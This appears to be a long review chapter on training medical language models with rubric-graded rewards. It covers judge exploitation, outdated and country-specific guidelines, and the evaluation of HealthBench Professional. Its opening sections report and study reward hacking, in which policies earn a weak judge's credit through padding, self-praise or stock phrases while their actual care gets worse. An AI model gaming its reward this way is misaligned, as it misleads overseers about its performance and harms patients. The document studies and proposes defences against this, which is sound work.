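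One option is to have a better judge periodically grade a sample of answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token as their training judge, GPT-4o-mini. On HealthBench Hard, the training judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy kept rising to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

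A gap between two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, so it doesn't prove exploitation. Yang and colleagues therefore look for the point where one score rises while the other falls, which a constant difference in strictness can't produce. But the difference may not be constant. If the second judge penalizes long answers, its scores will fall as answers get longer, even if their content gets no worse.

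Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this doubt by adding a flaw to the reward themselves. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because they knew the size of the bonus, they could separate it from the ordinary score. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

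On HealthBench questions, hacking began between steps 68 and 460, depending on the feature. It tended to start earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary training made both good answers and the feature more common. A bonus for particular output formats led to no hacking on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those formats by chance.

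The starting model scored 42.8% on HealthBench. Training without a planted bonus raised this to 47.4%, while training with a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. That bonus is large, and real judges may have weaker biases. The experiment shows that one flaw in a judge can make a medical model worse than it was before training, but not how often this happens in practice.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They first let the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions. They then measure how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

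$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\ln \pi(y \mid q) - \ln \pi(y \mid q, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here, y is an answer the policy wrote after seeing the rubric, |y| is its length in tokens, and π gives its probability under the policy. Suppose the typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60), or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap narrows to −0.09, because the policy is now more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

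The panel gave the starting model's answers 75% of the available points when the model saw the rubric, compared with 25% when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score for answers written without the rubric above 38%, so the rubric-guided answers remained a useful target throughout.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91–0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing about when the panel's scores peaked. For policies of three sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45–1.81 points when stopping at the training judge's highest score.

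This method takes little compute and avoids a modest amount of wasted training, but it can't detect a bad rubric because the target consists of answers written to satisfy that rubric. If the rubric rewards padding and ignores false claims, the gap to the target will keep narrowing as the policy learns to pad.

### Changing the judge or the reward

Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it kept the exploitation rate low and led to a higher HealthBench score. It also reduced the loss in rubric-free quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the 7-point scale. However, a stronger judge costs more to run, and a newer model isn't necessarily strong enough. When Fan and Yoon trained a policy with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the policy's reward rose while its scores from three stronger judges fell. The same happened with GPT-4o-mini.

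Fan and Yoon's own remedy, MetaRubric, makes the judge look for evidence before giving credit. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1. One is for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, another for whether it contains the required information or action, and the last for whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

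In the stent example, the judge might still give 0.9 for satisfaction, but if it gives 0 for coverage because the answer never asks where the patient lives, the credit is 0. An answer that states the wrong dose might get 1 for coverage but 0 for satisfaction, and would also get no credit. One model gives all three scores, so a judge that finds content that isn't there when it checks the criterion may repeat the error when it checks coverage.

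MetaRubric adds a check that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. A small model reads only the policy's answer, then takes a multiple-choice quiz on the facts that answer should contain. Training also pairs each question with a version in which one important fact, such as the patient's age, has changed, so that a standard reply can't satisfy both. Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails and rewrites unclear criteria.

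The table gives scores for the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard. Dr. GRPO is the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8% | 10.6% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 7.2% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by about 2.5–3 points for every policy, but Dr. GRPO achieved most of that gain by changing only the update rule. Fan and Yoon ran each setup once, so the remaining differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO, which are less than a point, could easily be due to chance. For the smallest Qwen policy, removing the evidence checks for missing content lowered the score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. These checks address the original problem most directly, but they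 seem to contribute less than the changing rubric.

The rewriting also needs clinical supervision. During training, the system revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria, which were written by physicians. It accepted a revision only if agreement with a reference panel improved and a separate review found that the meaning hadn't changed. A fresh copy of Qwen3-4B trained on the finished rubric alone scored 9.0%, below the 10.6% from GRPO with a fixed rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they follow the policy's mistakes as training proceeds. It is also possible that the new wording suits one particular policy without describing good medical advice any better.

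Rubric dropout, a much simpler method tested by Yang and colleagues, ignores a random 30–50% of a question's criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned to open every reply with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organization, the summary will earn that reward only when the criterion is kept. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

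Randomly leaving out criteria is less effective when some of them are duplicates. If three criteria all reward good organization and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups similar criteria and keeps or drops each group as a whole, which they report improved the stronger judge's scores further.

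Over steps 400–600, Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter medical policy an average score of 28.2% without dropout, 29.2% with about 30% of the criteria dropped, and 30.1% with about 50% dropped. The smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained 1.7 points with about 30% dropped and nothing with about 50% dropped. Gains were larger on science questions, up to 7 points.

Dropout slows the decline more than it improves the best result. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% at the higher dropout rate. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have a slightly better model than one who trained with dropout for all 600 steps. Dropout is most useful to developers who have no second judge to find that peak, but it leaves much of the false credit. At the higher rate, criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected made up 37%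 of all criteria, compared with 40% without dropout.

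## When the right answer depends on date and place

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward bad advice, because a criterion may be out of date or fit only one country. For example, a program could check a short answer to "At what age should I start having mammograms?" against a key, but the recommended age for starting these breast cancer X-rays changed in the United States in 2024 and is different in the United Kingdom.

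### One question, several correct answers

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel of volunteer experts that grades preventive care for people without symptoms. Its *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Issues Final Recommendations* (2016) recommended regular breast cancer screening for women aged 50–74 and left women in their forties to decide with their doctors. The full recommendation set the interval at two years and allowed women to start earlier if they valued the possible benefits more than the possible harms.

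On 30 April 2024, the USPSTF stopped advising that women in their 40s decide individually whether to start screening. *Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74 for women at average risk.

The UK's National Health Service invites women to breast screening for the first time between the ages of 50 and 53 and then every three years until their 71st birthday, according to its page *Who breast screening is for*. *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, a leaflet for England updated in October 2025, gives the same ages. The wording differs in Wales, where Public Health Wales' *Your invitation* gives the 70th birthday as the end point.

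| Advice | Start | Interval | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2016 | 50, or an individual decision at 40–49 | 2 years | 74 |
| US, 2024 | 40 | 2 years | 74 |
| England | First invitation between 50 and 53 | 3 years | 71st birthday |
| Wales | First invitation between 50 and 53 | About 3 years | 70th birthday |

Suppose a US physician wrote a rubric for the question in 2023 with the criterion "Says that routine screening starts at 50 and that starting earlier is a personal decision", and a colleague changed that criterion in 2025 to "Recommends a mammogram every two years from 40". The table shows how a perfect judge would apply each criterion to three replies.

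| Reply | 2023 criterion | 2025 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Every two years from the age of 40." (correct in the US now) | Not met | Met |
| "Routinely from 50. In your forties, it's up to you." (correct in the US until 2024) | Met | Not met |
| "The NHS will first invite you between 50 and 53, then every three years." (correct in England) | Not met | Not met |

The older criterion penalizes the current US answer, and both criteria penalize the answer an English patient needs. Updating the rubric therefore fixes the scoring only for US patients.

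During training, the 2023 criterion would push a policy back toward the old advice. Suppose the criterion is worth 8 of the rubric's 20 points, and the policy writes eight replies that all earn the other 12. Six give the current US advice and score 0.6, while two give the 2016 advice and score 1. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.173, so GRPO gives the outdated replies an advantage of +1.73 and the current ones −0.58. Reducing the criterion to a single point would not change these advantages, because the replies differ only on this criterion and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a real group, where replies also differ on other criteria, a smaller weight would do less damage.

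### Where old advice survives

The 2016 advice stood for more than eight years, long enough to appear in many leaflets, news stories and forum posts that end up in pretraining text. From 2009 until then, the panel had advised against routine screening for women in their forties. New pages also repeat old advice to explain what has changed. The panel's 2024 page, for example, gives the previous recommendation next to the current one, and a model trained to predict the next word learns from both.

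Further training on the new guideline may not replace what a model learned earlier. Li and colleagues continued training several models on the 55 cancer-treatment decision trees behind their MedGUIDE benchmark, then tested them on questions made from the same trees. Most models improved only slightly. Putting the relevant tree in the prompt worked much better for most models, and raised one medical model's weighted accuracy from 0.230 to 0.462. The trees weren't selected for reversing earlier advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model unlearns an old recommendation, but it does suggest that further training on a guideline is a weak way to change a model's answers.

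An answer key records what was correct when someone wrote the exam, and a key based on a cancer guideline can go out of date within months. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds its lung cancer benchmark from a guideline by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American body whose guidelines doctors widely use. The benchmark uses version 3.2025, the third version of that year's edition.

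Preference labels are harder to correct because they don't record which advice the clinician had in mind. Suppose 300 clinicians compared "start at 50" with "start at 40" before the advice changed and chose 50, and 100 compared the same replies afterwards and chose 40. A reward model fitted to all 400 choices would give the old advice a 75% chance of winning, which is a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, under the Bradley-Terry formula. Another 200 labels favoring 40 would only make the two replies equally likely to win. To give the current advice a 73% chance, developers would need about 815 new labels in total, including the first 100, or they could find and delete the 300 old ones. A fitted reward model keeps the old preference until someone retrains it, and a policy trained with DPO learns that preference directly from the labels.

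A judge's own knowledge is also outdated. If the criterion is "Gives the currently recommended starting age", the judge has to supply the age and may use an outdated 50. Writing "Says 40" avoids this, but that criterion will be wrong when the recommendation next changes. "Says 40" is still better, because a reviewer can see and correct a number written in the criterion but can't see the one the judge would supply.

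Outdated criteria are hardest to notice when developers use them for both training and testing, because the policy's score rises as it learns to give outdated advice.

Users also bring outdated advice into their questions. Someone might write, "I'm 42, so I have eight years before my first mammogram, right?" Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes a similar test that inserts a false premise into a question, such as a treatment that doctors have abandoned. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on treatment decisions fell from 0.62 to 0.33 when the question contained misinformation, but only to 0.60 when it contained irrelevant details. The false premises included plain errors as well as superseded advice, so the drop may be different for advice that was once correct and appears often in the model's training data.

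Developers could measure this problem directly by asking a model about recommendations that have been reversed and sorting its answers into current, superseded and otherwise wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the last two. If a model gets 30% of these questions wrong because it gives last decade's advice, it needs newer sources, but those wouldn't fix a model that makes random errors at the same rate. Asking each question with and without the date would also show whether the model can give the current advice but does so only when told the date.

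### How care differs between countries

Screening ages are not the only thing that varies with place. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, is a useful guide to other differences because it includes local practice in a bank of 73 general criteria, which physicians drew on when they wrote the rubric for each case. The table pairs some of the local criteria with invented replies that would be good elsewhere but that the criteria would penalize.

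| What differs | Criterion in the Chinese bank, in brief | Good reply it would penalize |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Uses Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, with Western ones further down | Follows NHS screening ages for a woman in Leeds |
| Drug availability | Doesn't suggest drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved | Recommends a drug approved only in the US to an American |
| Disease prevalence | Reflects local infections and drug resistance | None, if the judge knows where the patient is |
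| Referral | Directs patients to the right tier of Chinese hospital | Tells a British patient to see a family doctor first |
| Emergencies | Urges immediate care where needed, for example "call 120" | Tells an American to call 911, if the judge insists on the number |
| Language | Uses expressions natural to the user's region | None, if the judge recognizes the dialect |

The same symptoms can call for more or less urgent advice depending on how common a disease is in the area. A child with a fever needs a prompt malaria test in a region where malaria is common, but for a child in Norway who hasn't travelled, the same recommendation would lead to an unnecessary visit.

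The language of a question doesn't reliably show where the person asking it lives. A question in English could come from London or Nairobi. A woman who asks about mammograms in Chinese may also live in London, where the NHS will invite her for screening, and a rubric that favors Chinese guidelines for every question in Chinese would reward advice that doesn't apply to her. The bank's criteria make sense for a service used in China, but developers who train one policy for many countries would have to tie each criterion to a place rather than a language.

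### A benchmark built for one health system

*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, and each case has exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case and refer to specifics such as a drug, dose or laboratory threshold, while the rest recur across cases.

The main score ignores answers that meet fewer than ten criteria. If an answer meets s of the 30, its score is:

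$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria therefore scores 0%, while one that meets ten scores 4.8%, fifteen 29% and all thirty 100%. The threshold comes from a trial in which physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases and met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. The 11 tested models met 39.6–52.1% across the whole benchmark. This difference is weak evidence that the models give better care, because a list of 30 criteria favors long, exhaustive answers and different graders scored the physicians and the models.

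GPT-5.2 had the highest main score, 32.9%, followed by Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, with 27.8%, so a model doesn't need to come from China to rank first on Chinese cases. On average, the models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of a case. They averaged 18.3% on tasks that required finding evidence or following guidelines, which was among their lowest results.

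These results don't show how many points the models lost because they hadn't learned Chinese practice. A model could miss a criterion about a Chinese guideline because it learned only the American one, or because it left out the topic. To separate these causes, researchers could state the patient's location in the question and have physicians write two rubrics for the same case, one for China and one for another country. If a model scored much lower with one rubric than with the other, the difference in location would be the likely reason.

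All 30 criteria also count equally, so recommending a drug the patient can't get lowers the score no more than an awkward explanation does. The paper leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work, and states that the benchmark would have to be validated again for use in another health system.

Building a local benchmark takes a lot of physicians' time. Writing each case took about 8–16 hours, depending on difficulty, and independent review took another 2–4. For 2,500 cases, that adds up to roughly 35,000–40,000 hours. The reported budget of about 1.6 million yuan works out to 40–46 yuan an hour, or around $6, so either the physicians earned very little or the time estimates are too high. At the $115–150 an hour that Mercor advertises for physicians, the same hours would cost $4–6 million for one country.

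### Whose practice the data reflect

Developers often can't tell which country's practice a benchmark reflects. *InclusionMed* collected 388 candidate medical benchmarks. Of these, 88% included English, and most listed an American or Chinese institution first. The paper then selected five benchmarks and tagged their 1,034 tasks. Only 338 tasks had an identifiable geographic setting, and 318 of those (94%) were set in the United States.

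That share overstates how American the collection is, because one of the five benchmarks consists of 75 cases about US healthcare administration, all of which state their setting. Many of the other 696 tasks may not depend on place. But a task can depend on place without naming one, as the mammography question does, and for those tasks the rubric writer assumes their own country without saying so.

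Raters have the same effect on preference data. If 80% of the clinicians who compare "start at 40" with "start at 50" practise in the US and the rest in England, a reward model will learn that the first reply wins 80% of the time. Every clinician may have chosen correctly for their own patients, but the model will score the American answer higher for everyone unless the question includes where the patient lives. Adding raters doesn't fix this, because the majority vote still depends on which country has more of them.

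Developers can reduce the problem by recording where each rater practises and telling raters where the patient lives. They could also measure it by asking panels from two countries to rate the same answers, first without the patient's location and then with it. If the panels disagree much less once they know the location, place explains part of what looked like ordinary disagreement between physicians. Any remaining disagreement may come from the physicians' training, habits or mistakes.

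### Linking criteria to dated guidelines

When a guideline changes, someone has to find every criterion that depended on it, which is very hard if the rubric cites no sources. Chen and colleagues argue that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. A reader therefore can't tell whether a criterion reflects a guideline or one physician's custom.

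The criticism is fair for factual recommendations. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, and without citations, a developer looking for those about breast screening would have to search by keyword and then guess which version of the guideline each physician had used. The criticism applies less well to criteria about tone, relevant questions or the right amount of detail, because there is often no guideline to cite.

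Their alternative starts with one guideline. A program collects the papers the guideline cites, the papers those cite, and the papers cited by those in turn, then freezes the collection. Another program turns the guideline into a map of conditions and treatments. Language models use this material to write questions, and for each question an automated agent identifies the relevant patient group, treatment, comparison and outcome. The agent searches for an answer in guidelines first, then in systematic reviews, randomized trials and weaker studies. It turns what it finds into criteria and records the source of each.

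The published set has 92 lung cancer questions and 1,691 criteria. Criteria for good content are grouped into three levels of importance, and criteria for errors are grouped by level of harm. The most serious errors, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, reduce the whole score to zero.

For the mammography question, a linked criterion might look like this: "Recommends a mammogram every two years from 40. Source: USPSTF, 30 April 2024. Applies to women in the US at average risk, aged 40–74." When the USPSTF publishes a new version, a developer can find all the criteria with that source and suspend them until a physician has checked them. Stating the population also prevents the criterion from being used for patients in England.

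Freezing the evidence makes scores reproducible, but the scores can't reflect later findings. The collection follows citations only backwards, so it leaves out any later paper that contradicts the guideline. A program compares each passage of an answer with the criteria for good content and deducts a little for anything that matches none of them, so a reply that correctly mentions a newer trial could lose points for irrelevance. If a new guideline recommended a drug that the old one had ruled out, the correct reply would score zero. Chen and colleagues leave updating the evidence to future work.

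The automated scoring agreed with the consensus of five senior experts 90% of the time. This supports the way the system applies its criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria are complete or still current. Chen and colleagues themselves say that people still need to check the rubrics. *InclusionMed* goes further and excludes benchmarks generated entirely by AI.

### Following a guideline's decision path

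Many guidelines have the form of a decision tree, in which each answer about the patient leads to the next branch and finally to a recommendation. Li and colleagues generated their questions by tracing every route through 55 NCCN trees covering 17 cancers. Language models wrote a patient description to fit each route. The correct option was the recommendation at the end of the route, and the tree's other recommendations served as wrong options. Filtering reduced 16,000 questions to 7,747.

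Generating questions from a decision tree gives training a reward that a program can check, and it simplifies updates. If the NCCN changes one branch, developers can regenerate only the questions that pass through it. A tree for breast screening could start with the country and then ask about age and inherited risk, so the American and English answers would be on separate branches and would not conflict.

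The generated questions can still be faulty. In an example from Li and colleagues, about a 32-year-old man with leukemia, the question text includes the plan to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy. The model must then choose the appropriate consolidation therapy, and the correct option is arsenic trioxide. A model could answer from the wording alone, without knowing the guideline or following any path.

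The method also works only for guideline trees without loops or ambiguous endpoints. Li and colleagues left out the rest, which probably include some of the decisions where doctors most need judgment. Access is another problem, because the NCCN publishes its guidelines as PDFs behind a login, so a program can't simply check for a new version each night.

### Grading with current sources

Developers could also keep the rubric unchanged and give the judge the current guideline whenever it grades an answer. This is plausible because Li and colleagues improved their models' results by putting the decision tree in the prompt, although those models were answering questions rather than grading answers. Finding the right guideline may be relatively easy. A small classifier they trained picked the correct one for a patient description 98% of the time, but it only had to choose among the benchmark's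 own trees. A real system would also have to pick the right country and version.

Even the right document can contain outdated advice. The panel's 2024 page includes both the old and the new mammography recommendations, so a judge given only the paragraph about the old one would grade answers against the wrong advice. Whoever prepares the guideline for the judge has to extract the current recommendation, along with its date and the population it covers.

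The amount of extra computation depends on how often the judge processes the guideline. One pass through the training set of Gunjal and colleagues takes about 2.4 million separate checks. If each check included 2,000 tokens of guideline, the judge would process 4.8 billion extra tokens. Developers could avoid most of this by retrieving the guideline once for each question, using it to update the criteria, and then grading as usual.

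Live sources also make results harder to compare. If a guideline changes between two tests, the same answer can get different scores, and a model may seem to improve or decline when only the guideline has changed. Chen and colleagues run their judges without outside retrieval for this reason. If developers stored the guideline version with every score, they could use current sources and still repeat an old test.

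An expiry date is a simpler safeguard for labels that have no link to a source. After a set period, developers would stop using a label until someone had reviewed it. But medical advice doesn't change on a schedule. A physician reviewing a January 2016 mammography label every two years would have confirmed it each time through January 2024. The advice changed in April 2024, and the label would have stayed in use for another 20 months, whereas a label linked to the guideline would have been flagged at once.

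At the ClinAlign project's rate of $2.16 per question, a quick review of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would cost about $11,000, so developers could afford to repeat it regularly. But ClinAlign's physicians spent 5.4 minutes on each question. At that pace, reviewers would have about half a minute for each HealthBench criterion, which is too short to look up a guideline. Developers would get more from the same money by linking criteria about doses, thresholds and screening ages to sources, and giving expiry dates only to the rest.

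### Rewarding the policy for asking where the patient lives

A policy can't choose the right guideline if the patient's country is missing from the conversation. Developers could add a criterion such as "Asks where the user lives", but a policy trained on it might include the question in every response, even when someone only wants to know what a mammogram is. The bank of criteria in *ClinConsensus* rewards a system for asking when information is missing, but also for giving whatever advice is safe in the meantime and for leaving out questions that wouldn't affect the decision.

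For the mammography question, a good reply can do this in three sentences: "In the US, the advice is a mammogram every two years from 40. In England, the NHS sends the first invitation between 50 and 53. Where do you live, and do you have a gene or a medical history that puts you at high risk?" An American or English reader can act on this without writing back, and everyone else knows what details to add.

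The rubric's criterion should then depend on whether the user has named a country. If they have, the answer should match that country's advice. If they haven't, the criterion might be "Doesn't give a starting age without saying where it applies". This is safer than rewarding the model for asking where the user lives, because the model can't satisfy it by adding a routine question to an answer that assumes the user is American.

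Developers also need to know which questions depend on place. They could draft criteria for the same question for two or three countries and compare them. If the criteria are the same, asking for the location earns no reward. If they differ, the training set should include several versions of the question, each with a different location, and one with no location. A policy that has memorized "40" would then fail the version set in England. Physicians who practise in those countries would need to check the drafts, which would increase the demand for raters, who are already scarce.

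### What guidelines can't settle

All of these repairs treat the guideline as the standard, but guidelines often conflict. Targeted Oncology's *USPSTF Lowers Age for Recommended Breast Cancer Screening to 40* reported that the American Academy of Family Physicians still supported the 2016 advice when the task force changed it. Two American doctors could therefore have given different starting ages that week, each backed by a professional body. A criterion linked to one body would have marked the other doctor's answer wrong. Citing a source doesn't settle which one should govern a criterion, so somebody has to choose one or allow for both.

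Guidelines also lag behind the evidence. According to the USPSTF, breast cancer incidence in women aged 40–49 rose noticeably faster from 2015 to 2019 than before, by an average of 2% a year. The panel changed its screening advice in 2024. A careful review takes time, and one trend alone wouldn't have justified a new recommendation. But in the years between, a doctor who encouraged a 43-year-old to start screening might have been reading the evidence well, and a rubric based on the 2016 advice would have given the doctor no credit.

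On some questions, the evidence doesn't support a recommendation either way. The panel doesn't advise for or against mammograms after 74, because no randomized trial of breast screening has included women of 75 or older. One set of models suggested a benefit at those ages, while a study that used observational data to imitate a trial found no benefit from 75 to 84. A good reply to a 77-year-old would explain this and ask about her health and what she wants. A criterion that required a yes or a no would reward replies for sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

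Language models also do worse on questions where evidence is missing or in conflict. In the lung cancer benchmark of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.68 on decisions that the guideline fully covered and 0.45 on these uncertain ones, where the other models scored below 0.35. Claude Opus 4 triggered 25% of the criteria for the most dangerous errors on the uncertain questions, compared with 3.3% on simple factual ones. The benchmark had only seven uncertain questions, with about 16 such criteria between them, so the 25% is probably four errors. The sample is too small to rank models, but the results suggest that rewards based only on clear recommendations would leave out the cases where a model most needs training.

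Even a clear and current recommendation doesn't fit every patient. The 2024 advice covers women with dense breasts or a mother or sister who had breast cancer. It doesn't cover women who carry a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation, had high-dose radiation to the chest when young, or have already had breast cancer. If a 30-year-old with a BRCA1 mutation asks when to start screening, the answer "at 40" could delay it by years, but a judge that has only the guideline's headline recommendation would give that answer full marks.

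Physicians therefore need to write the exceptions, even if a program drafts everything else. For each linked criterion, they could list the patients it doesn't apply to and say whether another professional body disagrees. They should also hesitate to attach a veto to a recommendation that differs between countries or professional bodies. A veto suits an error that is dangerous everywhere, such as telling a woman with a new breast lump to wait for her next routine mammogram.

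## Testing whether a higher reward means better care

Even a rubric with current sources and well-chosen exceptions is only a proxy for good advice. Developers need tests that don't reuse the rubric to find out whether training on it improved care, but many published tests reuse much of it.

### What a test shares with training

Tests of whether a higher reward means better care differ in how closely they resemble the training reward. The most similar tests score answers to new questions with the same kind of rubric, often using the same judge. Reviews by clinicians who don't know who wrote the answers are less similar, because clinicians can object to something no criterion mentions. Trials with users are less similar still, because a person also has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Patient outcomes are the least similar to the reward, but they measure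 care most directly.

| Test | What it may share with the reward | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out rubrics | Style of criteria, judge, developer | Whether the policy does well on new questions |
| Blinded clinician review | Clinicians' tastes, such as a liking for detail | Whether doctors notice faults the rubric omits |
| Trials with users | The doctors' idea of the right decision | Whether people decide better with the advice |
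| Patient outcomes | Nothing, if someone else measures them | Whether people get better |

Testing a policy on new questions protects against memorization but not against a biased judge. Suppose training raises a policy's score from 40% to 50%, with 6 points coming from better advice and 4 from stock phrases that the judge wrongly rewards. If the same judge grades the answers to new questions, it will reward those phrases again, and the gain will still appear to be 10 points. A judge without that bias would measure a gain of 6 points. Neither judge will penalize a dangerous error that the rubric omits.

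If the same developer builds the training reward and the test, that is a problem even when the judge and the questions are new. The same physicians may shape both, as at OpenAI, and the company also chooses which results to publish. A policy that scores high is still better if the shared criteria are right, but the test can't show whether they are.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for verified US health professionals. OpenAI's *Making ChatGPT better for clinicians* lists three kinds of task: questions about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make OpenAI's models fail. The selection also favored conversations that were difficult for those models.

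Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on the benchmark and reported the benchmark's main figures in *MDIA*. OpenAI kept 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Physicians' answers scored 43.7, although the physicians worked in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder and Becker's both put the comparison with doctors in their headlines (*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

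OpenAI keeps the original HealthBench's scoring formula but now adjusts the score for length, because long answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the rule, in which L is the number of characters in the final response:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, one of 3,000 loses 2.9 points, and one of 1,000 gains 2.9. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. All the scores in the table are OpenAI's own.

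| Model | Unadjusted score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

The Astra figures are corrected values. OpenAI published the first set on 3 September and replaced it on 22 September after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

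The penalty is too small to stop a policy from padding its answers. Suppose one criterion is worth 5 of a rubric's 30 points, or 16.7% of the score. The penalty for adding a paragraph of 500 characters, about 80 words, is 1.47 percentage points, so the paragraph raises the expected score if it has more than about a 9% chance of meeting that criterion. A policy trained on the adjusted score would still learn to add paragraphs that usually earn nothing.

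On the original HealthBench, the penalty is twice as steep and changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 before the adjustment and Astra 56.9, but Astra's answers are about a quarter shorter, and after the adjustment it leads 58.3 to 56.5. Whether Astra is the better model on that test therefore depends on how much a shorter answer is worth, which is set by the size of the penalty. The penalty is steepest on HealthBench Hard, at 3.92 points per 500 characters. Unless OpenAI caps the bonus for short answers, an empty reply there would gain 15.7 points, more than 40% of Astra's score of 36.6.

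OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress because it believes the original benchmark is close to the point where only noise separates the best models. *InclusionMed*, a paper from outside the company, supports this. It tested eight models of very different strength on the original HealthBench and left the benchmark out of its index because the scores differed so little, with a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

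OpenAI says that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions did. That would be useful evidence, but the company gives no figures. The other tests are also internal, so they may reflect the same physicians' ideas of a good answer.

### Why 59 against 43.7 doesn't settle who is the better doctor

The difficult examples are not the reason for doubt, since they should lower the models' scores more than the physicians'.

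A model that covers every topic scores better on the test, but it may or may not be more useful to the person who asked. Suppose a colleague asks a cardiologist when to restart a blood thinner after a procedure, and she replies in two lines with the right day and dose. If the rubric also has criteria for explaining the bleeding risk, listing interactions and recommending follow-up, she earns only part of the credit, though her colleague may already know all of that. The bonus for brevity can add back at most 5.9 points.

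A second doubt is that the judge might favor phrasing like its own. *InclusionMed* followed the official settings, in which GPT-5.4 grades the answers. At launch, GPT-5.4 therefore graded its own answers, using its developer's rubrics. The published scores don't rule out this bias.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points for their system's score on the 525 tasks. If the physicians' score and GPT-5.4's are about as uncertain, the 4.4-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, but the 15.3-point gap for ChatGPT for Clinicians could not.

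The comparison also leaves out most of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient, reading the whole record, ordering a test and looking again the next day. A mistake in a chat reply loses some points, which is far less serious than a prescribing mistake that can kill someone. The comparison also has no group of physicians working with the model, which is how ChatGPT for Clinicians is meant to be used.

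### Changing the judge, the context or the test

Scores on HealthBench Professional shift by several points even when the medical advice stays the same. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who both work for TietAI, show this with a system the company develops, which passes each question through a series of specialized steps built on Google's Gemini models.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final version scored 62.7, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The paper treats this 3.7-point lead as only a hint, since it could be due to chance. The scoring formula it gives also has no length penalty. If its score is unadjusted while OpenAI's is adjusted, applying the penalty to the final version's average response length of 2,789 characters would cut the lead to 1.4 points.

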